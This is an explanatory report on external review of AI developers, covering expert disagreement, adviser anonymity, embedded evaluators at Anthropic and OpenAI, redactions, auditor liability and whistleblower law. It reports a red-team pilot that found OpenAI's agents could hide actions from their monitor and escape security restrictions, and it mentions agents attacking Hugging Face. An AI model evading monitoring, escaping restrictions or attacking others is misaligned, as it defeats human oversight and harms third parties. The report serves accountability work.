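OpenAI's public explanation overlaps with the council's advice. The company said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The council's warning about minors was also supported by the Journal's report that OpenAI's age-detection system at one point misclassified about 12% of under-age users as adults. With around 100 million under-age users a week, that would have meant millions of teenagers. OpenAI replied that the system performed to industry standards and that no system would be foolproof. The council may have been right about the risks even if its advice did not change the decision.

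### When the experts disagree

Eight advisers reportedly agreed about adult mode. Larger groups often split, and the way a company summarises their views can hide the split.

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks eight clinicians to score a chatbot's response to a suicidal user from 1 (dangerous) to 10 (safe). Five give it 9 and three give it 2. The average is about 6.4, which suggests mild approval, though no clinician gave a score near that. The median is 9, which does not reflect the three low scores at all. If the three clinicians who gave those scores are the panel's only specialists in suicide prevention, their scores may deserve the most attention, but a reader who sees only "eight clinicians, average 6.4" cannot know that.

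Real panels can disagree this sharply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four AI models to invented mental-health prompts. After training together on the scoring guide for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists worked separately, without knowing which model had written each response. They scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm, for a total of 8,640 ratings.

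The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between the responses rather than differences between raters or error. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and the researchers treated anything below 0.40 as poor. The values for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the range only to 0.223 to 0.556.

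Agreement was lowest on whether the chatbot had been clear about its limitations, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 (0 means agreement no better than chance). One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 because they wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not claim to be providing therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2, so an average of 3 would have represented neither standard.

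The psychiatrists also disagreed most where a mistake could be most dangerous. Their scores typically differed from the average by about 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD. The paper's abstract says disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but in the results it was slightly higher for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, at 0.602 against 0.598.

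The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, who used a new scoring guide on isolated responses rather than whole conversations. The intraclass correlation also tends to be low when the responses are similar in quality, because there is less real variation for raters to detect. The researchers call for replication. When they polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the audience was also almost evenly split, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026). The poll is weaker evidence than the study, but it makes it less likely that the three psychiatrists were unusual.

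Clinicians can agree much more closely under other conditions. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a safety test for mental-health chatbots, reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among practising clinicians who rated simulated conversations. The clinicians used a scoring guide that its designers had narrowed and reorganised over time, and more specific questions probably help. However, high agreement does not show that the experts are right, and Jafari and colleagues warn that if experts discuss their scores until they converge, the result may measure conformity rather than independent judgement.

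OpenAI deserves credit for reporting that its own clinicians reached the same verdict on a response 71–77% of the time. But this is a raw percentage, and some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two clinicians each approved 80% of responses at random, they would both approve 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time. Actual agreement of 74% would then be only 6 percentage points above chance out of a possible 32, a corrected score of about 0.19. If each approved half the responses, the same 74% would give a score of 0.48. Readers need the approval rates to know which score is closer to the truth. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) makes the same criticism of an earlier study of AI training, which reported 72–77% agreement without correcting for chance.

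### Whether to name the advisers

There are three main arguments for withholding advisers' names. Advisers may speak more candidly, since few academics would use the phrase "sexy suicide coach" in a signed public statement. Anonymity may also protect them from harassment when they work on subjects such as suicide, pornography or weapons. And a junior specialist may defer less to a famous colleague if nobody knows who said what. People inside a company have their own reasons for caution. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that Ryan Beiermeister, an OpenAI vice president who opposed adult mode, later lost her job, and that she and the company disagree about why.

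Withholding advisers' names from the public helps protect them from harassment and encourages some kinds of candour. It does not stop panel members who know each other from deferring to one another, and collecting each person's view before they confer is a better remedy for that. The developer also still knows who the advisers are and can decide not to consult them again. An expert who worries about losing that work would need an intermediary to pass on the advice without a name, so that it is anonymous to the developer as well as the public.

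Publishing advisers' names lets readers check whether they are competent in the relevant field and whether they have a financial or professional interest in the outcome. Naming them also gives them some responsibility for their work. A named expert can object publicly if the company misdescribes the advice, unless a contract forbids it. Outside evaluators under contract to a developer raise similar questions about payment and independence.

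Medical journals have tested whether reviewers do worse work when they have to sign it. Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) ran a trial at the *BMJ*, reported in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, that randomly assigned reviewers either to reveal their names to the authors or to withhold them. The quality of the reviews did not differ significantly, but 35% of the reviewers asked to reveal their names declined to review, compared with 23% of the others.

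*Open peer review* (Walsh, Rooney and colleagues, 2000) reports a similar trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry*. About three-quarters of the reviewers agreed to sign their reviews. Signed reviews were somewhat better and more courteous, but the reviewers who signed were also more likely to recommend publication. This is a concern for safety advice, because named advisers may likewise be less willing to oppose an unsafe release.

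Wider publicity seems to put off more people. In *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*, Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) found that telling reviewers this had no significant effect on the quality of their reviews, but 55% of the reviewers they approached declined to take part in the trial.

These trials weaken the claim that experts need secrecy to do good work. They support the narrower concern that naming reviewers shrinks the pool of people willing to review and may soften their recommendations. Journal reviewers also face different pressures from a developer's advisers, because they usually work unpaid and judge another academic's paper, while an adviser may be judging a product that the client wants to sell.

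### How two public bodies handle names

The United Kingdom's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) began advising the government on COVID-19 in early 2020 without a published list of participants. That April, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that the policy followed security advice and was meant to protect members from lobbying and other unwanted influence.

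Secrecy made it harder to know who else attended the group's meetings. Later in April the *Guardian* reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended some. Downing Street replied that he was not a member. The government published a list of participants in early May and began releasing minutes at the end of the month. The public could use the list to assess the group's range of expertise, but needed the minutes and papers to learn what it had concluded. OpenAI has named the members of its council but has not published minutes or an equivalent record.

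The US National Academies, which produce scientific reports for the government, separate the two kinds of disclosure in another way. Reviewers are anonymous to the authors while they comment on a draft. The published report names the reviewers, but their comments stay confidential. US law requires the Academies to publish the names of the principal outside reviewers when a report advises a federal agency. The reports also state that the reviewers did not endorse the conclusions or see the final draft. A similar caution would improve most companies' claims of expert review.

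A developer could adapt this by naming its advisers after a decision and publishing their main objections without attributing them. It could also publish how many advisers were for and against. Individual positions would stay private if the panel split five to three, but a unanimous count would reveal them all. OpenAI's council would have faced that problem over adult mode. Advisers should therefore know before they speak what the company intends to publish.

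### Questions to put to a claim of expert review

A company that has good reasons to withhold names can still answer most of these questions:

- **What did the company ask the experts to do?** Writing sample answers or comparing two models is different from judging whether a product is safe enough to release.
- **Which version did they see?** The company may have changed the product after the review, or tested a safeguard that it did not deploy.
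- **What are their specialties, and how many worked on each question?** A total of 170 clinicians could include two or 100 specialists in suicide prevention.
- **Who selected and paid them?** The answer should cover other work for the company and any later job there.
- **How did their views divide?** Ask for the spread of scores, especially on the most dangerous cases, and for an agreement figure that allows for chance.
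- **Did anyone advise against release, and how did the company respond?** OpenAI's February update shows that a company can truthfully describe working closely with a council without mentioning its objection.
- **Can the advisers correct the company's account in public?** A non-disclosure agreement may prevent even a named expert from doing so.
- **Who made the decision after receiving the advice?** Ask that person which advice they rejected and why.

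## Setting up outside review that someone answers for

Claims of expert review are hard to check because the company usually chose the experts, set their task and summarised their answers. A contract for an outside review can settle in advance who chooses the reviewers, sets their task and summarises their findings. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed guide to these choices. It describes reviews in which an independent party checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework.

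A company with an undemanding framework could pass such a review easily. Homewood and colleagues use the term "adequacy review" for a separate assessment of whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough. Anyone commissioning a review should decide which question they want answered. The evaluator METR has assessed something closer to adequacy in its work on Anthropic's Risk Reports. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. A reviewer who checked only whether Anthropic had written the report its policy required would have found no problem.

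### Who selects and pays the reviewer

The candidates include the large accounting firms, model evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, consultancies, security auditors and law firms. Homewood and colleagues suggest one of the Big Four accounting firms for a minimal review, with an evaluation firm added for a more ambitious one. The combination makes sense because accountants are used to checking whether an organisation follows its procedures, but few could judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was sound.

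Developers currently choose their own outside reviewers. Experts have raised this as a threat to independence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. A reviewer who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be gentle, even if unpaid. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this objection by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the reviewers the company selects. A regulator or board committee that selected the reviewers itself would be further from the people under review.

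METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access and free tokens, the units in which they measure model use (METR's *Featured Research* mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI). METR raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so it could afford to lose one developer's tokens, but losing access would hurt it more because donors cannot replace that.

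Donors can have interests too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many evaluators belong to one network that grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risk. He points to people who move between organisations. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser at the evaluator Transluce, and Page Hedley, who runs the standards group Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties do not show that anyone softened a finding, and donors worried about extinction might even prefer alarming results. A review should list its authors' funders and recent employers so that readers can look for bias in either direction.

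The groups Bak-Coleman criticises have proposed their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says developers should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. It also calls for funding that continues after an unflattering report. The rule on other business matters most for consultancies. Anthropic is working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as an evaluator, so Accenture should disclose what else it sells to Anthropic or builds on its models.

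### What the reviewer may see

Homewood and colleagues divide the evidence into four kinds. Structural information, such as an organisation chart, shows who is supposed to decide. Procedural information, such as internal reports, shows how the company puts its rules into practice. Operational information, including staff interviews, shows whether people follow the procedures. Technical information covers the models, the code and the monitoring systems. A reviewer who saw only structural information could confirm that OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but not that the group met before a particular release.

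The reviewer also needs something definite to check. Safety frameworks contain many vague phrases, so one option is to rewrite the framework as a list of controls and test each one. For instance, the rule that the Safety Advisory Group reviews every release in scope could become: "For each model released this year, the file contains a recommendation from the group dated before the release." An assistant could check that in an afternoon, and a missing date would be hard to justify.

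A reviewer should see the private and public versions of a document together. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version gave a less certain estimate. The central figure was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but only someone with both versions could see how much it left out. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic had already given METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of that earlier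 report.

Developers have real security reasons for limiting access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though that count covers all kinds of suppliers, not only reviewers. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers as it vets its own staff, keeping documents in a secure room and logging the files each reviewer opens.

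### Getting staff to speak freely

Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about compliance problems they have kept from senior management, but also list self-censorship as a practical obstacle to a review. An engineer may fear being blamed for a mistake or breaking a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in a dispute over contact with outsiders probably added to such fears.

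The remedies borrowed from auditing are to choose a competent reviewer, appoint an internal liaison, and separate and monitor the reviewers' duties. These are better at controlling cost and leaks than at encouraging candour, and some could make self-censorship worse. A liaison saves time by arranging meetings, but if every interview request goes through the liaison, management learns who talked. A log of the files a reviewer opened protects trade secrets, but may let the company work out who suggested looking at those files.

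Private interviews are a more direct remedy. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff", and METR made a similar proposal to developers in October 2026. But METR held only about fifteen interviews for one assessment at Anthropic, and the reviewers in a pilot at OpenAI spoke to only about a dozen people. A manager who knows the list could probably guess which of them described a skipped test. The source is harder to identify if the reviewer chooses the interviewees, speaks to more people than necessary and quotes nobody recognisably. If only two engineers knew about the test, though, no interview technique will hide the source, and the employee has to depend on a promise of no retaliation and whatever law backs it.

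### METR's access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two arrangements made public in October 2026 show how much the terms of outside review can differ. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". On 22 October, Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, described a pilot at OpenAI that summer. Rein works for METR, and Kaufman for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

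| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Six METR staff | One person from each organisation |
| Period | Under way by 15 October 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | The system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents for misbehaviour |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's risk assessors have | Code, monitor settings, internal documents and technical staff |
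| Excluded | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Changes to the monitoring system after 21 July |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic has no veto | A broad summary for the public and a 61-page report for OpenAI |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose that it had |

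Anthropic's exclusions of customer data and lawyers' advice are ordinary. The company withholds model architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, though it will try to share details when a question depends on them. It has also restricted access to the team's material, so that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see it. The arrangement covers only METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, is in a lower tier and needs the company's approval to publish.

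The OpenAI pilot was much narrower, but its reviewers still found serious problems. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents escape their security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

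OpenAI escorted the reviewers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. These restrictions are reasonable for people reading a company's security code, but anyone repeating the exercise should keep escorts out of the interviews.

### Who controls the redactions

The weakest term of the OpenAI pilot was the one on redactions. If a reviewer cannot say that a company removed something, readers cannot tell a complete summary from a heavily cut one. METR had earlier obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That report opened with a statement that no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions beyond what the text noted. Rein and Kaufman's organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

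On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on work begun in August. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. Because Anthropic's terms allowed METR to describe redactions, readers know that evidence is missing, but they still cannot check the estimate themselves.

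A time limit would help, because a figure for computing power that is commercially sensitive in November may be harmless two years later. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for a time-limited process, restricted to protecting intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety. Intellectual property needs the closest attention, because much of what determines a model's risk is also commercially valuable. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that this overlap was a main point of disagreement between evaluators and developers.

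### The Hugging Face inquiry

An earlier METR inquiry shows what reviewers can do in very little time. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reposts the opening of their account, states that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

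The inquiry is fairly accountable. It has three named investigators, a stated period and a statement on redactions, so a journalist or legislator knows whom to question and about what. Its independence is more doubtful, because the company under investigation decided whether to let the investigators in and could redact their account. The inquiry also covered only one week in July, so it could not have uncovered the dozens of other incidents that California's attorney general later alleged. An invited reviewer can explain an incident that the company has chosen to open up, but it may take a subpoena to find the others.

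OpenAI has since agreed to longer reviews, signing agreements with four outside groups in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with a right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week, on-site review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Apollo's description of "scoped rules of access" supports this criticism.

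### Whether the developer must answer

A thorough review can still change nothing if a finding of non-compliance has no consequences. Homewood and colleagues give three possible responses to such a finding: delay nothing, delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. Even their most comprehensive package requires only the second. That is sensible, because a missing signature on a training record should not delay a security fix. But the contract has to define the key areas before anyone knows which ones the company will fail.

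METR and Anthropic have come close to a proper written exchange. After METR criticised the February 2026 Risk Report, it prepared an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) published both versions with an appendix on the differences, and committed to writing another review if the final text changed its opinion. An outsider can therefore follow both the objection and the response. By contrast, the public record of OpenAI's response to the summer pilot is a general assurance that the company patched the flaws.

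Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months for all but the most minimal approach. METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A yearly review could arrive after the company had already replaced the model, so a major release or a serious incident should also trigger a review.

### What laws and pledges require of auditors

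Illinois comes closest to requiring a named auditor. SB 315 requires the lead auditor to sign the yearly audit, which gives whoever receives it a person to question. The statute or the contract needs separate provisions to make auditors liable for careless work and to protect those who criticise a client.

California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report an auditor's misconduct, which would make auditors easier to identify and discipline. SB 813, another California bill from that year, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage, so the main legal protection would have gone to the company rather than its auditor. Both bills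 are subject to amendment, so anyone relying on them should check the latest text and whether it became law.

Developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. The accord is voluntary and also covers internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A voluntary pledge cannot make an auditor liable to the public or protect one from a lawsuit. The accord's effect depends on the contracts companies sign, and OpenAI presents its four November agreements as fulfilling its commitment.

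General law does not fill the gap. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that an auditor owes its ordinary duty of care to the client and has narrower liability to people it intended the report to influence. That case concerned financial losses from a company's accounts, but a customer who lost money after trusting a favourable safety audit could expect the auditor's lawyers to argue something similar.

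### How securities law treats named experts

American securities law has a stricter rule for experts. A company selling shares to the public files a registration statement, which includes the prospectus for investors. If the statement names an accountant, engineer or other professional as having prepared or certified part of it, section 7 of the Securities Act of 1933 requires that person's written consent. The company also needs consent to quote or summarise an expert's report as the expert's own opinion.

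Under section 11 of the same act, investors can sue an expert who consented to be named if the expert's part contained a materially false or misleading statement when the filing took effect. The expert is not liable for the rest of the document. The expert has a defence if they investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true, but the company has no such defence. Directors benefit from naming an expert because they face a lighter test for the parts they left to the expert.

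A company can avoid the consent rule by using an expert's work and presenting the conclusion as its own. The company and its directors then have to defend the conclusion without the expert's authority. It would be good for AI companies to face the same choice. OpenAI could attribute a safety finding to its currently unnamed clinicians only if it named them and they agreed to the wording. Otherwise, it could make the claim itself without mentioning them.

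The consent rule would transfer to AI safety more easily than the liability. Investors' losses are easy to measure from a share price, but the harm from a bad safety review may be diffuse or years away. Few unpaid evaluators could afford insurance against that liability, and some medical journal reviewers withdraw when they must give their names. A fair compromise would hold reviewers liable for statements they knew to be false or had no reasonable basis for, and protect their honest conclusions. Reviewers also need protection from the client, which is why the AI Evaluator Forum asks for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits.

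### A short model protocol

The forum's letter cites AEF-1, a set of standard terms that METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use. A board or regulator could add the following terms to a contract. The time limits are suggestions.

1. A board committee or regulator appoints the reviewer. The report lists the reviewer's funders, recent employers and other business with the developer.
2. The reviewer sees the redacted and unredacted versions of every relevant document, and chooses whom to interview without a manager or escort present.
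3. The lead reviewers sign the report and approve any sentence in which the developer cites them. The developer publishes their names when it releases the model. If publication would endanger someone, a regulator holds the name and publishes it after 12 months, unless it records a new reason for delay.
4. Any reviewer who disagrees can attach a dissent. The developer may redact it only under the rules that apply to the main report.
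5. The developer logs each redaction with its location, its category, the person who approved it and the date it expires. The reviewer states publicly whether the missing material affected the conclusions.
6. Within 30 days, a named executive replies in writing to each recommendation, either accepting it with a deadline or rejecting it with reasons. For recommendations that the reviewer marks as urgent, the reply comes before release.
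7. The reviewer tests the fixes and publishes the result.

For OpenAI's summer pilot, the sixth step would have named an executive and set a deadline for each flaw. The seventh would have determined whether agents could still hide their actions from the monitor. Neither step requires publishing the technical details of the exploit, which OpenAI would have good reason to redact.

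## Checking whether whistleblower law protects a given person

Contract terms can protect an outside reviewer, but an employee who reports a skipped safety test depends mostly on whistleblower law. The United States has no general federal whistleblower statute for private-sector workers. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, describes a patchwork of state statutes, federal statutes for particular industries such as railways and food, and court-made rules whose effect is hard to predict. Two people who report the same danger can therefore have very different protection.

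Six questions show where a person stands. A "no" to any of the first three normally ends the claim, so it makes sense to take them in this order:

1. Does the law cover the person? Many statutes leave out contractors, volunteers or people who have left.
2. Does it cover the subject? Some laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, while others also protect reports of danger.
3. Does it cover the recipient? A report to the attorney general may count when the same report to a newspaper does not.
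4. What did the person have to believe, and on what evidence?
5. Who has to prove why the employer acted?
6. What can the person obtain if she wins?

### California's general statute

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so their staff would usually start with section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which applies to every industry. It protects an "employee", meaning "any person employed by an employer, private or public", according to CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice from a California state university. Independent contractors fall outside that definition. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that she is really an employee, but she would be taking a risk.

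Under the text in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), an employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that what she reports breaks a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal rule. She does not have to be right, but she must be able to point to the law she had in mind. She can report to a government agency, to a manager with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. She can also testify to a public body holding an inquiry. The section does not protect a disclosure to a journalist.

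The section helps people in safety jobs because it applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties", so a company cannot defeat a claim by arguing that a tester who reported a problem was only doing her job. Ganz and Koch warn in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026) that employers may make that argument where a statute does not rule it out. The section also protects an employee whom the company merely suspects of reporting, or who is related to someone who reported. The protection for relatives could matter in the Bay Area, where couples often both work in AI.

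If the company punishes her, the employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that her report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much harder standard, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. These rules are in the neighbouring section 1102.6, and SB 53 repeats them for its own claims.

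An employee who wins her lawsuit can recover damages and her lawyers' fees. The company may also owe her a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year. At that rate, the penalty for one violation is less than a week's pay, so the lawsuit is a much stronger deterrent than the penalty.

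### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws like California's are designed for employees who see an offence and report it. This works reasonably well in an old industry, where legislators have already prohibited most of the dangerous conduct, but it can fail badly with a new technology. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose safety tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to get round, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model. When Bullock and Arnold wrote, it was highly uncertain whether any of this was illegal, so an employee who reported it in confidence to the right agency might have had no remedy if the company dismissed her.

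Courts can take years to settle such questions. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, the file-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time judges ruled on it, new services with slightly different technology had appeared, and their legality remained unsettled until the Supreme Court ruled in 2005. A whistleblower who had to prove a violation before then would have had to guess whether those services were breaking the law.

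Some legislatures had already dealt with this problem. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". New York's law also covers dangers, including significant harm to a single person, and extends to contractors. An engineer in a developer's New York office may therefore be better protected than a colleague doing the same job in San Francisco.

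### What SB 53 added

SB 53 gave every employee at a frontier developer more legal protection by making more conduct illegal. An employee who tells the government that a large developer has broken its own framework or misled the public about catastrophic risk is now reporting a legal violation, and section 1102.5 protects her whatever her job is. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for "employees who are not covered employees". LawAI regards the increase in reportable safety issues as the act's main success, and this increase probably helps more people than the protection written specifically for AI staff.

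That special protection is in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces in full. The section allows a covered employee to report a danger even if the company has broken no law. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". She can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem.

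Whether the law protects a person depends on the definition of a covered employee, which FindLaw gives as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI finds that this could be read broadly or narrowly, so a court may have to decide which reading applies. The Labor Code counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only loss of property, so on a broad reading the definition covers anyone who works on information security. On a narrow reading, it covers only the few members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks.

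The act requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, either with workplace notices or in writing once a year. An employee who receives an individual notice should keep it, because it is some evidence that the company considered her covered. It is weaker evidence if the company sent it to everybody.

Earlier drafts protected more people. A version of the bill before the California Legislature (2025) let "an employee" use the anonymous internal reporting channel, without limiting it to certain jobs. LawAI's guide, written before the act passed, described a bill that protected both employees and contractors. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An analysis for the California Legislature dates a major set of Assembly amendments to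 5 September 2025, but its summary focuses on the new duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. Comparing the successive texts would show exactly when the bill stopped covering contractors and employees in other jobs.

The Legislature also made one change in whistleblowers' favour, lowering the threshold for catastrophic harm from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. That is still high for someone deciding whether to report. A risk to exactly 50 people does not meet it, and neither does a danger that might kill hundreds in separate incidents. The danger must also arise in one of the ways the act lists. The list excludes cyberattacks that a person directs and detailed help with conventional explosives.

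The belief required also differs between parts of the act. A covered employee may use the anonymous internal channel if she acts in "good faith", but the ban on retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". LawAI notes that she could therefore use the channel as intended and still have no claim under the act if the company discovered her name and dismissed her.

SB 53's most useful remedy is probably an early court order that stops the retaliation while the case continues. A covered employee who asks for one has to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The act did not raise the $10,000 penalty for retaliation, even though a large developer can owe $1 million for a false statement about its safety practices.

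An employee should also check whether her employer is a frontier developer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. More companies may have passed the computing threshold since then, but companies do not always publish how much computing power they have used.

### The European directive

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers far more people. It protects workers, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, "volunteers and paid or unpaid trainees", and people who work under contractors and suppliers. It also covers job applicants and former workers, as long as they learned the information through work or recruitment. The directive also protects relatives and colleagues who could suffer retaliation.

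Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to reports of infringements of the act. The report must still concern a breach of EU law, but the directive defines a breach to include conduct that would "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules. This helps a person who sees a company follow the wording of a safety duty while making the duty useless. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Releasing a model with a safeguard that staff know to be inadequate may therefore infringe the act, even though it might not violate American law.

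The person needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information is true and within the directive's scope. She may report inside the company or go straight to a competent authority. The authority must acknowledge the report within seven days and normally give her feedback within three months. Ganz and Koch recommend both deadlines to American legislators. Unlike the two California statutes, the directive also gives her the right to go public if the authority takes no appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

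The burden of proof is also lighter than in California, because she does not have to prove that the report contributed to the harm. Once she shows that she reported and then suffered harm at work, the court must presume retaliation, and the employer has to justify what it did. The remedies include interim relief and compensation, but member states write the detailed rules, so a researcher in Dublin and one in Paris need advice on different national laws. Someone employed in San Francisco will usually have to rely on American law, even if her company sells the model in Europe.

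### The federal bill

The U.S. Congress could replace some of this patchwork by passing the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792). Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. H.R.3460 is the companion bill in the House of Representatives.

The bill would protect reports about an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". A vulnerability is a security failure that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. A violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second kind would cover many dangers that break no law. It sets no minimum number of deaths and does not list the ways the harm must occur.

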